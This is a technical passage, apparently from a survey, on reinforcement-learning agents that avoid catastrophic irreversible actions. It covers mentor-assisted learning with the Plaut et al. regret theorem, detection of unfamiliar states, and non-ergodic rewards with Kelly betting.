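The mentors in the first two rows have an easier job than Kosoy's because they never have to choose the best action. The theorems about reward hold even for a bad mentor, though the agent may then do badly too. Safety still depends on the mentor. If the mentor presses the red button once and survives, pressing it is no longer unprecedented, and the pessimistic agent's theorem doesn't cover the second press. With the harm bound, safety depends instead on whoever defines harm and supplies the evidence about it.

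Like Hutter's theorem, all three proposals require the truth to have positive prior weight. In the class of all computable environments, that weight may be tiny. If it is $2^{-100}$, a 95% guarantee from the harm bound requires an $\alpha$ below $10^{-31}$, and with an $\alpha$ that small, the set may contain a theory that predicts disaster for almost any action. A smaller class allows a larger $\alpha$ but may exclude the truth.

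Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when the agent's theories exclude the true one. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only two theories, that the chance of heads is 60% or that it is 40%. Each extra head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, so a surplus of ten heads makes it 58 times as likely as the second. An equal surplus of tails does the reverse. If the tosses continue forever, the agent becomes almost certain of each theory in turn, infinitely often, and any estimate of harm that depends on which theory is true swings back and forth too.

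*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) starts from this problem, arguing that no class small enough to compute with can contain an exact model of the real world. Each of its agent's hypotheses is a set of environments, and the agent plans for the worst environment in each set. A hypothesis can therefore be right about some features of the world and leave the rest open. In tests with this kind of uncertainty, the agent had better worst-case performance than an ordinary Bayesian agent.

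## Asking for help when no state ever repeats

The Bayesian agents that ask a mentor for help need either a short list of hypotheses or a posterior that no computer can calculate exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses no prior over environments. Its agent asks for help whenever its situation is too different from those it has asked about before. The paper bounds the agent's risk of causing a catastrophe but leaves open whether the agent can also match its mentor's reward in an MDP with irreversible actions. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) proves that it can. The final version, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2026), derives the result from ordinary learning algorithms in three steps.

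### One run with a mentor on call

The agent has a single run of $T$ steps, without resets or discounting. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space, so there can be infinitely many states and the agent may never see the same one twice. The MDP has finitely many actions and may be multichain. At any step, the agent can ask what the mentor would do in the current state. The mentor follows a fixed policy $\pi^m$, which need not be optimal. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores its own rewards.

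To measure regret, imagine that the mentor and the agent each start from the same state and run separately for $T$ steps. With $s^m_t$ for the mentor's states and $s_t$ for the agent's, regret is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-\sum_{t=1}^T r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the regret is $T-1$. Early mistakes therefore count in full, unlike in Mentee's theorem. The aim is for both the regret and the number of questions to grow more slowly than $T$.

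### Local generalization

If no state repeats, an answer about one state is useless unless it also says something about others. Bayesian agents connect states through their hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues instead assume local generalization, which means roughly that an action the mentor chose in a similar state is nearly as good in this one. In an MDP, there must be a constant $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

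$$\big\|P(s,\pi^m(s))-P(s,\pi^m(s'))\big\|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Here $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and the left-hand side is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Both actions are taken in state $s$, but one is the mentor's choice for $s$ and the other is the mentor's choice for $s'$. With $L=2$, using the mentor's choice from a state 0.01 away changes the probability of any outcome, however bad, by at most 0.02.

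In an example from Plaut and colleagues, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also suits a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that treats size as a single number, but a better description would place the two cases far apart. The agent only has to measure how far the current state is from the nearest relevant state it has asked about. It doesn't need to know $L$ or have the better description itself.

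Like a prior, local generalization lets the agent draw conclusions about actions it has not tried, but it doesn't specify which environments are likely. Without some assumption of this kind, an agent that asks for help only occasionally can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor follows a simple rule.

### Why the mentor's rule must be simple

Local generalization is also not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in the worst case any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than $T$ is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never does.

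Suppose each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. Which action is safe varies between sections without any pattern. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. In the others, it guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

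Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is simple in one of two standard senses:

- Its VC dimension is finite. This is the largest number of states at which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, suppose the mentor runs a machine fast below some load and slowly above it. The class of all such rules has VC dimension 1, because no rule of this kind picks "slow" at the lower of two loads and "fast" at the higher.
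- Its Littlestone dimension is finite. This is the number of mistakes that the worst possible sequence of states can force on the best learner. The load rules fail this stricter test if the load can be any number in a range, because the next load can always fall where the learner is still unsure.

If the VC dimension is finite, the environment must also be $\sigma$-smooth, meaning that the probability it gives any set of states is at most $1/\sigma$ times the set's probability under some fixed baseline distribution. This prevents it from repeatedly producing the exact states on which the learner would make mistakes. If the baseline is uniform over a continuous region, smoothness rules out deterministic transitions. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, smoothness is unnecessary. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, relies on the same two conditions.

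### Acting only near a precedent

The agent combines a default learner, which would do well if there were no catastrophes, with a test of familiarity. In the version that Plaut and colleagues spell out in full, each step goes as follows:

1. The default learner has a weighted list of policies that approximates $\Pi$. It uses the weights to propose an action.
2. The agent looks for a precedent, which is an earlier unfamiliar state where it asked for help and the mentor chose this same action. If there is one within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
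3. If there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state as a new precedent.
4. With probability $k/T$, whether or not the state is familiar, the agent also uses the mentor's answer to train the default learner. Policies that disagree with the mentor lose weight.

Suppose the mentor switches from "fast" to "slow" at a load of 0.47, and the agent has one precedent for each, "fast" at 0.30 and "slow" at 0.50. Let $\varepsilon=0.1$. At a load of 0.45, the default learner correctly proposes "fast", but the nearest precedent for "fast" is 0.15 away, which is more than $\varepsilon$, so the agent asks. If the learner had wrongly proposed "slow", the agent would have gone ahead, because the precedent for "slow" is only 0.05 away. Local generalization ensures that this mistake changes the probability of any outcome by at most $0.05L$.

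### From ordinary learning to few questions

The proof is a chain of reductions, each showing that an algorithm for one problem can be used to solve the next. It starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. If the mentor's policy is in the class, this learner makes at most $d$ mistakes when the class has Littlestone dimension $d$. If the class instead has VC dimension $d$, the bound is of order $d\log T+1/\sigma$.

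The first reduction gives this learner an answer at only $k$ random steps on average. It still makes at most $d$ mistakes on those steps. Because they are a random sample of the run, it makes at most about $(T/k)\,d$ mistakes in all. For $T=10^8$, $k=10^6$ and $d=1$, that is 100 mistakes. Without the assumption that the class contains the mentor's policy, the usual bound counts only the mistakes beyond those the best policy in the class would make, and it is of order $\sqrt T$, which is too weak for the later reductions.

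### From few mistakes to a small total risk

The second reduction adds the familiarity test. Each mistake now happens within $\varepsilon$ of a precedent, so it adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, the 100 mistakes add at most $0.01L$ over the whole run.

The test adds a limited number of questions. Among the unfamiliar states where the default learner had proposed the right action, any two with the same action are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the later one would have been familiar. Only about $(1/\varepsilon)^n$ such states fit into a region one unit wide, which for $n=1$ is 10,000 per action. Unfamiliar states where the learner was wrong add at most another 100 questions. Most of the questions in this example are the million random ones that train the learner.

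Ordinary online learning requires only that the average loss per step go to zero, which doesn't rule out catastrophe. An agent that runs an extra 0.1% risk of catastrophe at each of a million steps has a tiny average loss, but its chance of surviving is about $e^{-1000}$. The total extra risk over a run therefore has to go to zero as runs get longer. The total can't shrink during a run, because each step can only add to it, but the designer can make it smaller for a longer run by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$ and a larger $k$.

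So the agent has to know $T$ in advance. Plaut and colleagues write that a standard trick removes this requirement by restarting the algorithm with a doubled $T$ whenever the steps run out. But the risk from the early, short phases does not shrink however long the agent continues, so the trick doesn't seem to preserve the guarantee about catastrophes.

### From a small total risk to high reward

The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. It shows that any agent with a small total risk in the sense above also has low regret in an MDP. The proof adds and subtracts the reward that the mentor would get in the agent's states, which splits regret into two parts:

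$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s^m_t,\pi^m(s^m_t))-r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))\big]}_{\text{state-based}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t\big[r(s_t,\pi^m(s_t))-r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{action-based}}.$$

State-based regret comes from being in worse states than the mentor, and action-based regret from choosing worse actions in the states the agent is in. If the agent takes a wrong turn into hell, that action adds at most 1 to the action-based regret, while the rest of the run can add as much as $T-1$ to the state-based regret.

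Action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, since each mistake loses at most 1 in immediate reward. For state-based regret, let $\Delta_t$ be the most by which the mentor's probability of being in a set of states at step $t$ exceeds the agent's, over all such sets. $\Delta_t$ starts at zero, and each step increases it by at most the difference in next-state probabilities between the agent's latest action and the mentor's.

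Plaut and colleagues bound the sum of these differences by picking any set of states for each step and treating failure to land in it as the catastrophe. The agent never observes the risk of catastrophe, so it behaves the same way however we define catastrophe. The bound $R$ on total extra risk therefore holds for every choice of sets at once, and $\Delta_t$ never exceeds $R$. The agent loses at most $R$ per step from being in worse states, or $TR$ over the run.

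In the example with $n=1$, $R$ is $0.01L$, so state-based regret is at most a million times $L$, while action-based regret is at most 100. If $R$ stayed constant as $T$ grew, the regret bound would grow linearly with $T$, because a permanent mistake can affect the whole run.

### The theorem for MDPs

Let the mentor's policy belong to $\Pi$, and let the MDP and the mentor satisfy local generalization with constant $L$. Suppose that either $\Pi$ has VC dimension $d$ and the transitions are $\sigma$-smooth for some $\sigma$ above 0 and at most 1, or $\Pi$ has Littlestone dimension $d$ and $\sigma=0$. Then the algorithm with $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ satisfies

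$$\text{regret}\in O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,(d\log T+\sigma^+)\Big),$$

$$\text{expected questions}\in O\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\,\big(d+\sigma^++\mathbb{E}[\text{diam}(\mathbf s)^n]\big)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma^+$ is $1/\sigma$, or 0 if $\sigma=0$, and $\text{diam}(\mathbf s)$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. The smoothness condition also applies to the starting state. The theorem covers the case of two actions. With more actions, the agent can run a separate learner for each one to predict whether the mentor would take it.

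The theorem allows any number of traps, and a trapped agent may lose all later reward. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, it is the first sublinear regret guarantee for general multichain MDPs.

### The effect of dimension

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks at a fraction $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ of all steps, and the same expression bounds its regret per step. For a hundred million steps, this gives:

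| State dimension $n$ | Greatest distance to a precedent, $\varepsilon$ | Share of steps with a question | Run length needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1% | $10^8$ |
| 3 | 0.01 | 10% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 0.19 | 43% | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 0.83 | 91% | $10^{404}$ |

The rate worsens so much because the agent has to cover the space with precedents, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. If each state were a raw colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, $n$ would be 12,288 and the agent would ask for help at 99.9% of steps. The omitted constants can worsen the rate further, since the term $\text{diam}(\mathbf s)^n$ is ten billion if $n=10$ and the visited states are at most 10 units apart.

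The algorithm in the 2024 paper asked even more often, at 4.6% of steps for $n=1$ and 64% for $n=10$, but its bound on the total risk was lower, about 0.002 instead of 0.01 for $n=1$. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples from the mentor before the run could improve the bounds a lot, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

### What the agent gives up without a prior

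The agent never models its environment or plans, so it needs no posterior over environments and no prior that includes the true one. It can also handle infinitely many states. It still needs a known class that contains the mentor's policy, and its weighted list of policies resembles a posterior over what the mentor might do. The proof guarantees an adequate list of at most $(41T)^d$ policies, but for $T=10^8$ and $d=5$ that bound is about $10^{48}$, far too many to use. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

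The agent also can't try to outperform its mentor, because it ignores rewards. If the mentor always runs a sturdy machine slowly, the agent learns to do the same and has no regret, although it could earn twice as much by running it fast. Kosoy's agent needs to see "fast" only once to adopt it permanently. If the mentor eventually causes a catastrophe, the safety guarantee is nearly worthless in the long run. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use of AI if nobody can supply an almost perfectly safe mentor for it.

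Finally, distance is a cruder guide than a good hypothesis. A Bayesian agent that has concluded that a machine is sturdy at every load doesn't need to ask about each new load, while this agent needs precedents across the whole range. If the truth is on her agent's list of hypotheses, Kosoy's bounds give about the same regret per step over a hundred million steps as the theorem does for $n=1$, but with about 100 questions instead of a million. Plaut and colleagues think it would be premature to abandon Bayesian methods entirely.

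### Can an agent tell that a state is unfamiliar?

The theorem assumes that the agent measures distances between states perfectly, and so can always tell whether a situation is unfamiliar. No perfect detector of unfamiliar situations exists, and an experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024) shows how detection can fail.

Trinh and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, acted as the mentor. They tried several rules for when the first agent should ask the mentor for help, each on 1,000 levels.

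Asking for help always worked better than acting alone. But an agent that asked when it was unsure which action to take usually asked only at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual observation worked better, especially when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the game instead of the raw image. No method beat asking at random moments, which did about as well as using the detector and clearly better than asking when unsure. This is probably because many of the random requests came before the agent had made its mistake.

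To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in a real deployment. Both did far better than asking at random. The rule given the raw image asked for help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was not. The rule given only the agent's internal representation asked at 6.1% of steps when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it was not, and tended to ask near ledges instead. The researchers conclude that the agent's representation probably leaves out the coin, because the agent never needed to see it during training. A level with a misplaced coin may therefore look familiar when measured in that representation.

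*YRC-Bench* (2025) is a wider test of when an agent should hand control to an expert, using simulated experts in three families of environments. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) studies a cruder form of caution, in which language-model agents could quit a task that seemed risky or ambiguous. On ToolEmu, a safety benchmark for such agents, the option to quit made them much safer and only slightly less helpful. The paper suggests that asking a clarifying question would often be better than quitting.

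### Learning when there is nobody to ask

Liaw and Plaut replace the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent sees a random input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs.

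One of their negative results is that an agent that always acts at the first step can have infinite expected regret, so some caution is necessary. This can happen when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite. The other is that even a cautious algorithm cannot guarantee sublinear regret if every input in a run of $T$ steps is at distance $T$. The policy might earn 1 each time or lose about $LT$ on the first try, and the agent has no safe way to find out which.

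Between these extremes, the algorithm tries the policy only on inputs within a distance of $\ln T$, about 18 for a hundred million steps. It divides this region into small cubes and follows the policy in each until the results show that it does harm there. It always abstains outside the region. A bad try can therefore lose at most about $L\ln T$, which is tolerable in a long run, and regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. However, the regret bound is weak. For $n=1$ and a hundred million steps, with a constant of 1, it is 0.73 per step even if no input falls outside the region.

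This agent learns from mistakes that are bad but not fatal, much as people become more careful about food after food poisoning. But in the model, the agent can make up for any single loss over a long enough run, so the result doesn't cover traps with no way out. Liaw and Plaut leave those to future work.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) covers irreversible transitions without a mentor, but only in finite MDPs. Its learning methods require the transition graph, which shows which states each action can lead to. An agent can use the graph to tell in advance that a move is irreversible. At the fork in HeavenHell, it could tell that neither branch has a way back, but not which one is heaven.

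## Repeated bets, where the average over runs misleads a single agent

An agent in a trap loses its future reward because it can't return to a better state. An agent can also lose nearly everything without a trap, by repeatedly accepting a bet that is favourable on average. This happens when rewards are non-ergodic in the second sense, meaning that the average over many runs differs from the average along one long run.

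### A good bet that ruins almost everyone

In the standard example, which Peters and Gell-Mann introduced in 2016, an agent tosses a fair coin in each round. Heads raises its wealth by 50% and tails lowers it by 40%. The average multiplier is $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$, so mean wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$. A long run contains about as many heads as tails, so typical wealth falls by about 5% per round, since $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$.

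After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the initial wealth, and median wealth is about 0.005 times the initial wealth. An agent needs at least 56 heads to end with more than it started with, which happens in 14% of runs. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 runs. After 1,000 rounds, only about one run in 7,000 ends with more than the initial wealth.

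### Ergodic rewards and ergodic environments

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, define an ergodic reward process for an agent with a fixed policy. With probability 1, the expected reward at every step $t$ must equal the average reward along a single run:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t]=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k .$$

In the coin game, the reward is the change in wealth. Its expected value in round $t$ is $5\times1.05^{t-1}$, which grows without limit. In almost every run, however, wealth goes to zero, so the agent loses 100 units in total and its average reward per round also goes to zero.

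A weaker version of the definition, asymptotic ergodicity, requires only that the expected reward approach the run's average as $t$ grows. Baumann and colleagues prove that this holds in a finite MDP if the policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, but not in a fixed cycle, and if each reward depends only on the current transition. An MDP that is ergodic under every policy therefore has asymptotically ergodic rewards, unless the policy produces a fixed cycle.

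An MDP can be ergodic in the sense that some policy can get from any state to any other, and the average reward over a single run can still differ from the expected reward. Suppose that state A gives a reward of 1 and state B gives 0, that the agent can stay or switch, and that a coin toss determines where it starts. If it always stays, its expected reward is 1/2 at every step, but each run averages either 0 or 1. Conversely, if the agent enters one of two branches and can never cross to the other, the rewards are still ergodic if both branches give a reward of 1 forever.

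The coin game fails for a different reason. If the state is just the face of the coin, each state is reachable from the other, but the rewards also depend on wealth. Adding wealth to the state fixes this but makes the number of states infinite, and the distribution of wealth never becomes stationary.

HeavenHell and its mirror image are non-ergodic in both senses. Under the earlier prior, the Bayes-optimal agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step, but this is an average over runs that no single run can achieve.

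### What a standard algorithm learns

Now let the agent choose what fraction $\alpha$ of its wealth to invest in each round. Its expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100(1+0.05\alpha)^T$, which is highest at $\alpha=1$. Its typical wealth changes each round by a factor of

$$\sqrt{(1+0.5\alpha)(1-0.4\alpha)},$$

which is highest at $\alpha=1/4$, where it is about 1.006. At $\alpha=1/2$ the factor is exactly 1, and an agent that invests more than half of its wealth each time will almost surely lose nearly all of it.

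Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained the widely used algorithm PPO on this game for 100,000 episodes. They ran the learned policy 100 times, for 1,000 rounds each. Median wealth fell from 100 to 0.00025, about the same as if the agent had always invested 69% of its wealth. When they used the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward instead, the median rose to 5,645.

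PPO's original policy did well on the objective it was trained on, with a mean wealth of about 48,000 over a million runs, compared with about 16,000 over 100 runs for the agent trained on logarithms. That objective favours a policy that ruins most agents. Baumann and colleagues explain that average-reward methods would not help, because they also take the expected value before the long-run limit.

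### Ways to make an agent aim for growth

Baumann and colleagues review three remedies. One is to transform the agent's total return so that its changes no longer depend on how large it already is. For the coin game, the right transformation is the logarithm, because every head then adds the same amount and every tail subtracts the same amount. In an unknown environment, the agent can estimate how the typical size $s(u)$ of the next change depends on the current return $u$, and use

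$$h(R)=\int^R\frac{du}{s(u)}.$$

In the coin game, $s(u)$ is proportional to $u$, so the integral is a logarithm. With a transformation learned in this way, PPO reached a median of 17,517. With a risk-averse exponential transformation, which is common in earlier work, the agent never invested. The learned transformation also helped a simulated robot arm cope with a longer link than it had trained with. However, the method has to observe a whole run before it can learn the transformation, and the transformation depends only on the return, not on the agent's state.

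*Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) instead adds an estimate of long-run growth to the usual objective, weighted by a setting $\lambda$. The estimate is the $N$th root of the total reward over $N$ steps, with the sign preserved, which greatly reduces the influence of rare large wins. With $\lambda=1$, the agent learns a winning policy in the coin game. The designer must tune both $\lambda$ and $N$, and the method currently works only with a finite set of actions. Its theory also assumes that the states are ergodic, so the method offers no protection against traps.

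The remaining remedy changes only the training. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, have the agent face the same choice many times within an episode, so that it experiences the effects of compounding. They test this by varying the probability $p$ of a loss and finding where the agent switches from a risky action to a safe one. If the risky action multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 and the safe one leaves it unchanged, an agent that maximises expected wealth switches at

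$$p_E=\frac{1-1.5}{0.6-1.5}\approx0.56,$$

while an agent that maximises growth switches at

$$p_T=\frac{\ln1-\ln1.5}{\ln0.6-\ln1.5}\approx0.44.$$

The fair coin lies between the two. Training on repeated choices moves the switch towards $p_T$, because the lucky runs that dominate the mean are too rare for the agent to encounter. The remedy works only when training is limited, because the objective is still expected wealth and an agent trained on enough runs would again learn to take the bet.

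So far, researchers have tried all three methods only in simple environments. In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) consider a different target, a measure of risk in long-run reward, such as the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. They show that the usual measures don't suit an agent that never stops learning, because a measure with a fixed end date ignores everything after that date, and the agent needs unlimited memory to calculate one without an end date.

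### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

Kelly showed in 1956 that a gambler who maximises expected log wealth also maximises the long-run growth rate, a result that *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for sequential decisions, restates for betting markets. If a bet wins with probability $p$ and pays $b$ units for each unit staked, the best fraction of wealth to stake, in the form given by *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), is

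$$f^*=\frac{bp-(1-p)}{b}.$$

In the coin game, the agent risks 40% of its investment to win 50%, so $b=1.25$ and $f^*=0.1$. To risk 10% of its wealth, the agent invests a quarter of it, as before.

A Bayesian agent can use the same rule when it doesn't know $p$. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over $p$ and sees 6 wins in 10 tosses. Its posterior mean is $(6+1)/(10+2)=7/12$. At even money, the expected change in log wealth from staking a fraction $f$ is

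$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f).$$

This is linear in $p$, so averaging over the posterior replaces $p$ with its mean, and the best stake is $2\times7/12-1=1/6$ of wealth. After another win the stake rises to 3/13, and after a loss it falls to 1/13. Browne and Whitt (1996) derive such policies for bets and investments with uncertain odds in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*. The agent has no reason to explore, because it sees how the coin lands whatever it stakes.

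An agent that has the same posterior but maximises expected wealth stakes everything on each toss. Its expected wealth after ten tosses is 23 times its current wealth, but it has only a 2.3% chance of winning all ten, and it ends with nothing if it loses any of them.

Overestimating the odds reduces growth more than underestimating them. For a coin that wins with probability $0.5+\delta$, *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a best stake of $2\delta$ and a growth rate of $2\delta^2$ when $\delta$ is small. At $\delta=0.05$, the best stake is 10% of the agent's wealth, which then grows by 0.5% per round. Staking 5% still gives 0.375% growth per round, but staking 20% gives none. According to *KellyBench*, the professional gambler Bill Benter staked only a fraction of what Kelly's rule recommends, to reduce the effect of errors in his estimates.

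The Bayesian log bettor has an unusually strong guarantee if it can bet on either side at even money. Each toss multiplies its wealth by twice the probability it gave to the outcome. After $T$ tosses, its wealth has therefore grown by a factor of $2^T\xi(h)$, where $\xi(h)$ is the probability its mixture gave to the whole history. For a bettor who knows the true odds $\mu$, the factor is $2^T\mu(h)$. Since $\xi(h)\ge w(\mu)\mu(h)$,

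$$\frac{\text{wealth of the Bayesian bettor}}{\text{wealth of the informed bettor}}\;\ge\;w(\mu).$$

With a prior weight of 0.01 on the truth, the agent always has at least a hundredth of the informed bettor's wealth. If the coin wins 60% of the time, the informed bettor's wealth typically takes about 230 rounds to grow a hundredfold, so the agent is never more than about 230 rounds of typical growth behind. With a uniform prior, the agent's wealth after $T$ tosses is at least $1/(T+1)$ of the informed bettor's. These bounds hold in every run, not just on average. They require that the agent's bets affect neither the coin nor what the agent learns about it, a condition that fails at the fork in HeavenHell.

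### What the expected-reward guarantees promise

Regret is a difference between expected rewards, so a policy can have zero regret and still ruin almost every agent that follows it. Suppose the coin game lasts 100 rounds and the agent's only reward is its final wealth, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always invests everything has zero regret, but in a typical run it loses 99.5% of its wealth. Without a limit on the number of rounds, the general theorems don't apply, because the rewards have no upper bound.

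Both problems disappear if the reward is the change in log wealth. In the coin game, this change lies between $\ln0.6\approx-0.51$ and $\ln1.5\approx0.41$, and its distribution doesn't depend on the agent's wealth. If the agent chooses from a finite set of stakes, the game becomes an ordinary bandit, so Hutter's theorem and the regret bounds for posterior sampling apply once the rewards are rescaled. In a bandit, the long-run average of a single run matches the expected value, so low regret also benefits the individual agent.

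Some problems with non-ergodic rewards don't need a new objective. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1% risk of destruction on each trip, while a safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a destroyed robot makes no more deliveries, so the safe route has the higher expected total reward from the 23rd trip on. The direct route is a trap in the usual sense, and an agent that knows the risk and plans far enough ahead avoids it.

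### Is expected reward the wrong target?

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson argued that maximising growth is a mistake for anyone who doesn't value wealth logarithmically, however long the series of bets. After 100 rounds of the coin game, an agent that invests everything has a mean wealth of 131 times its initial wealth, compared with 3.5 times for one that invests a quarter. Someone who values every unit of wealth equally should prefer the first, since the mean already takes into account how rare the lucky runs are. In a later essay, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (reprinted in 2011), Samuelson conceded that someone who maximises mean log wealth would almost certainly beat him in the long run, but he still chose to bet according to his own taste for risk.

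*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2015) defends log betting, partly because it maximises median wealth. In the same example, median wealth is 1.9 times the initial amount for the agent that invests a quarter and 0.005 times for the agent that invests everything. Baumann and colleagues argued in 2023 that the single run is what matters to the people affected. A high average over many journeys does not help a passenger in a self-driving car if half the journeys are very fast and the other half end in a crash.

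However, a strategy that wins in the long run can take many rounds to pull ahead reliably. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* shows this for risky bets, such as many business ventures. After 100 rounds of the coin game, an agent that invests a quarter has only a 69% chance of being ahead of one that invests half. The chance reaches 96% after about 1,000 rounds.

Expected wealth can also be a sensible target for a group. If a hundred agents invest everything, toss separate coins and share their wealth equally after each round, each agent's wealth typically grows by about 4.9% per round, close to the 5% growth in expected wealth.

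Samuelson's objection is right if the reward measures what one values, because expected reward is then the correct target by definition. But designers often reward money or points as a stand-in for what they want, and they may care mostly about the one run they will see. The logarithm of that quantity can then be a better reward, though it also creates an extreme preference. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an agent with this reward refuses any bet that could lose it everything, however small the risk or large the prize.
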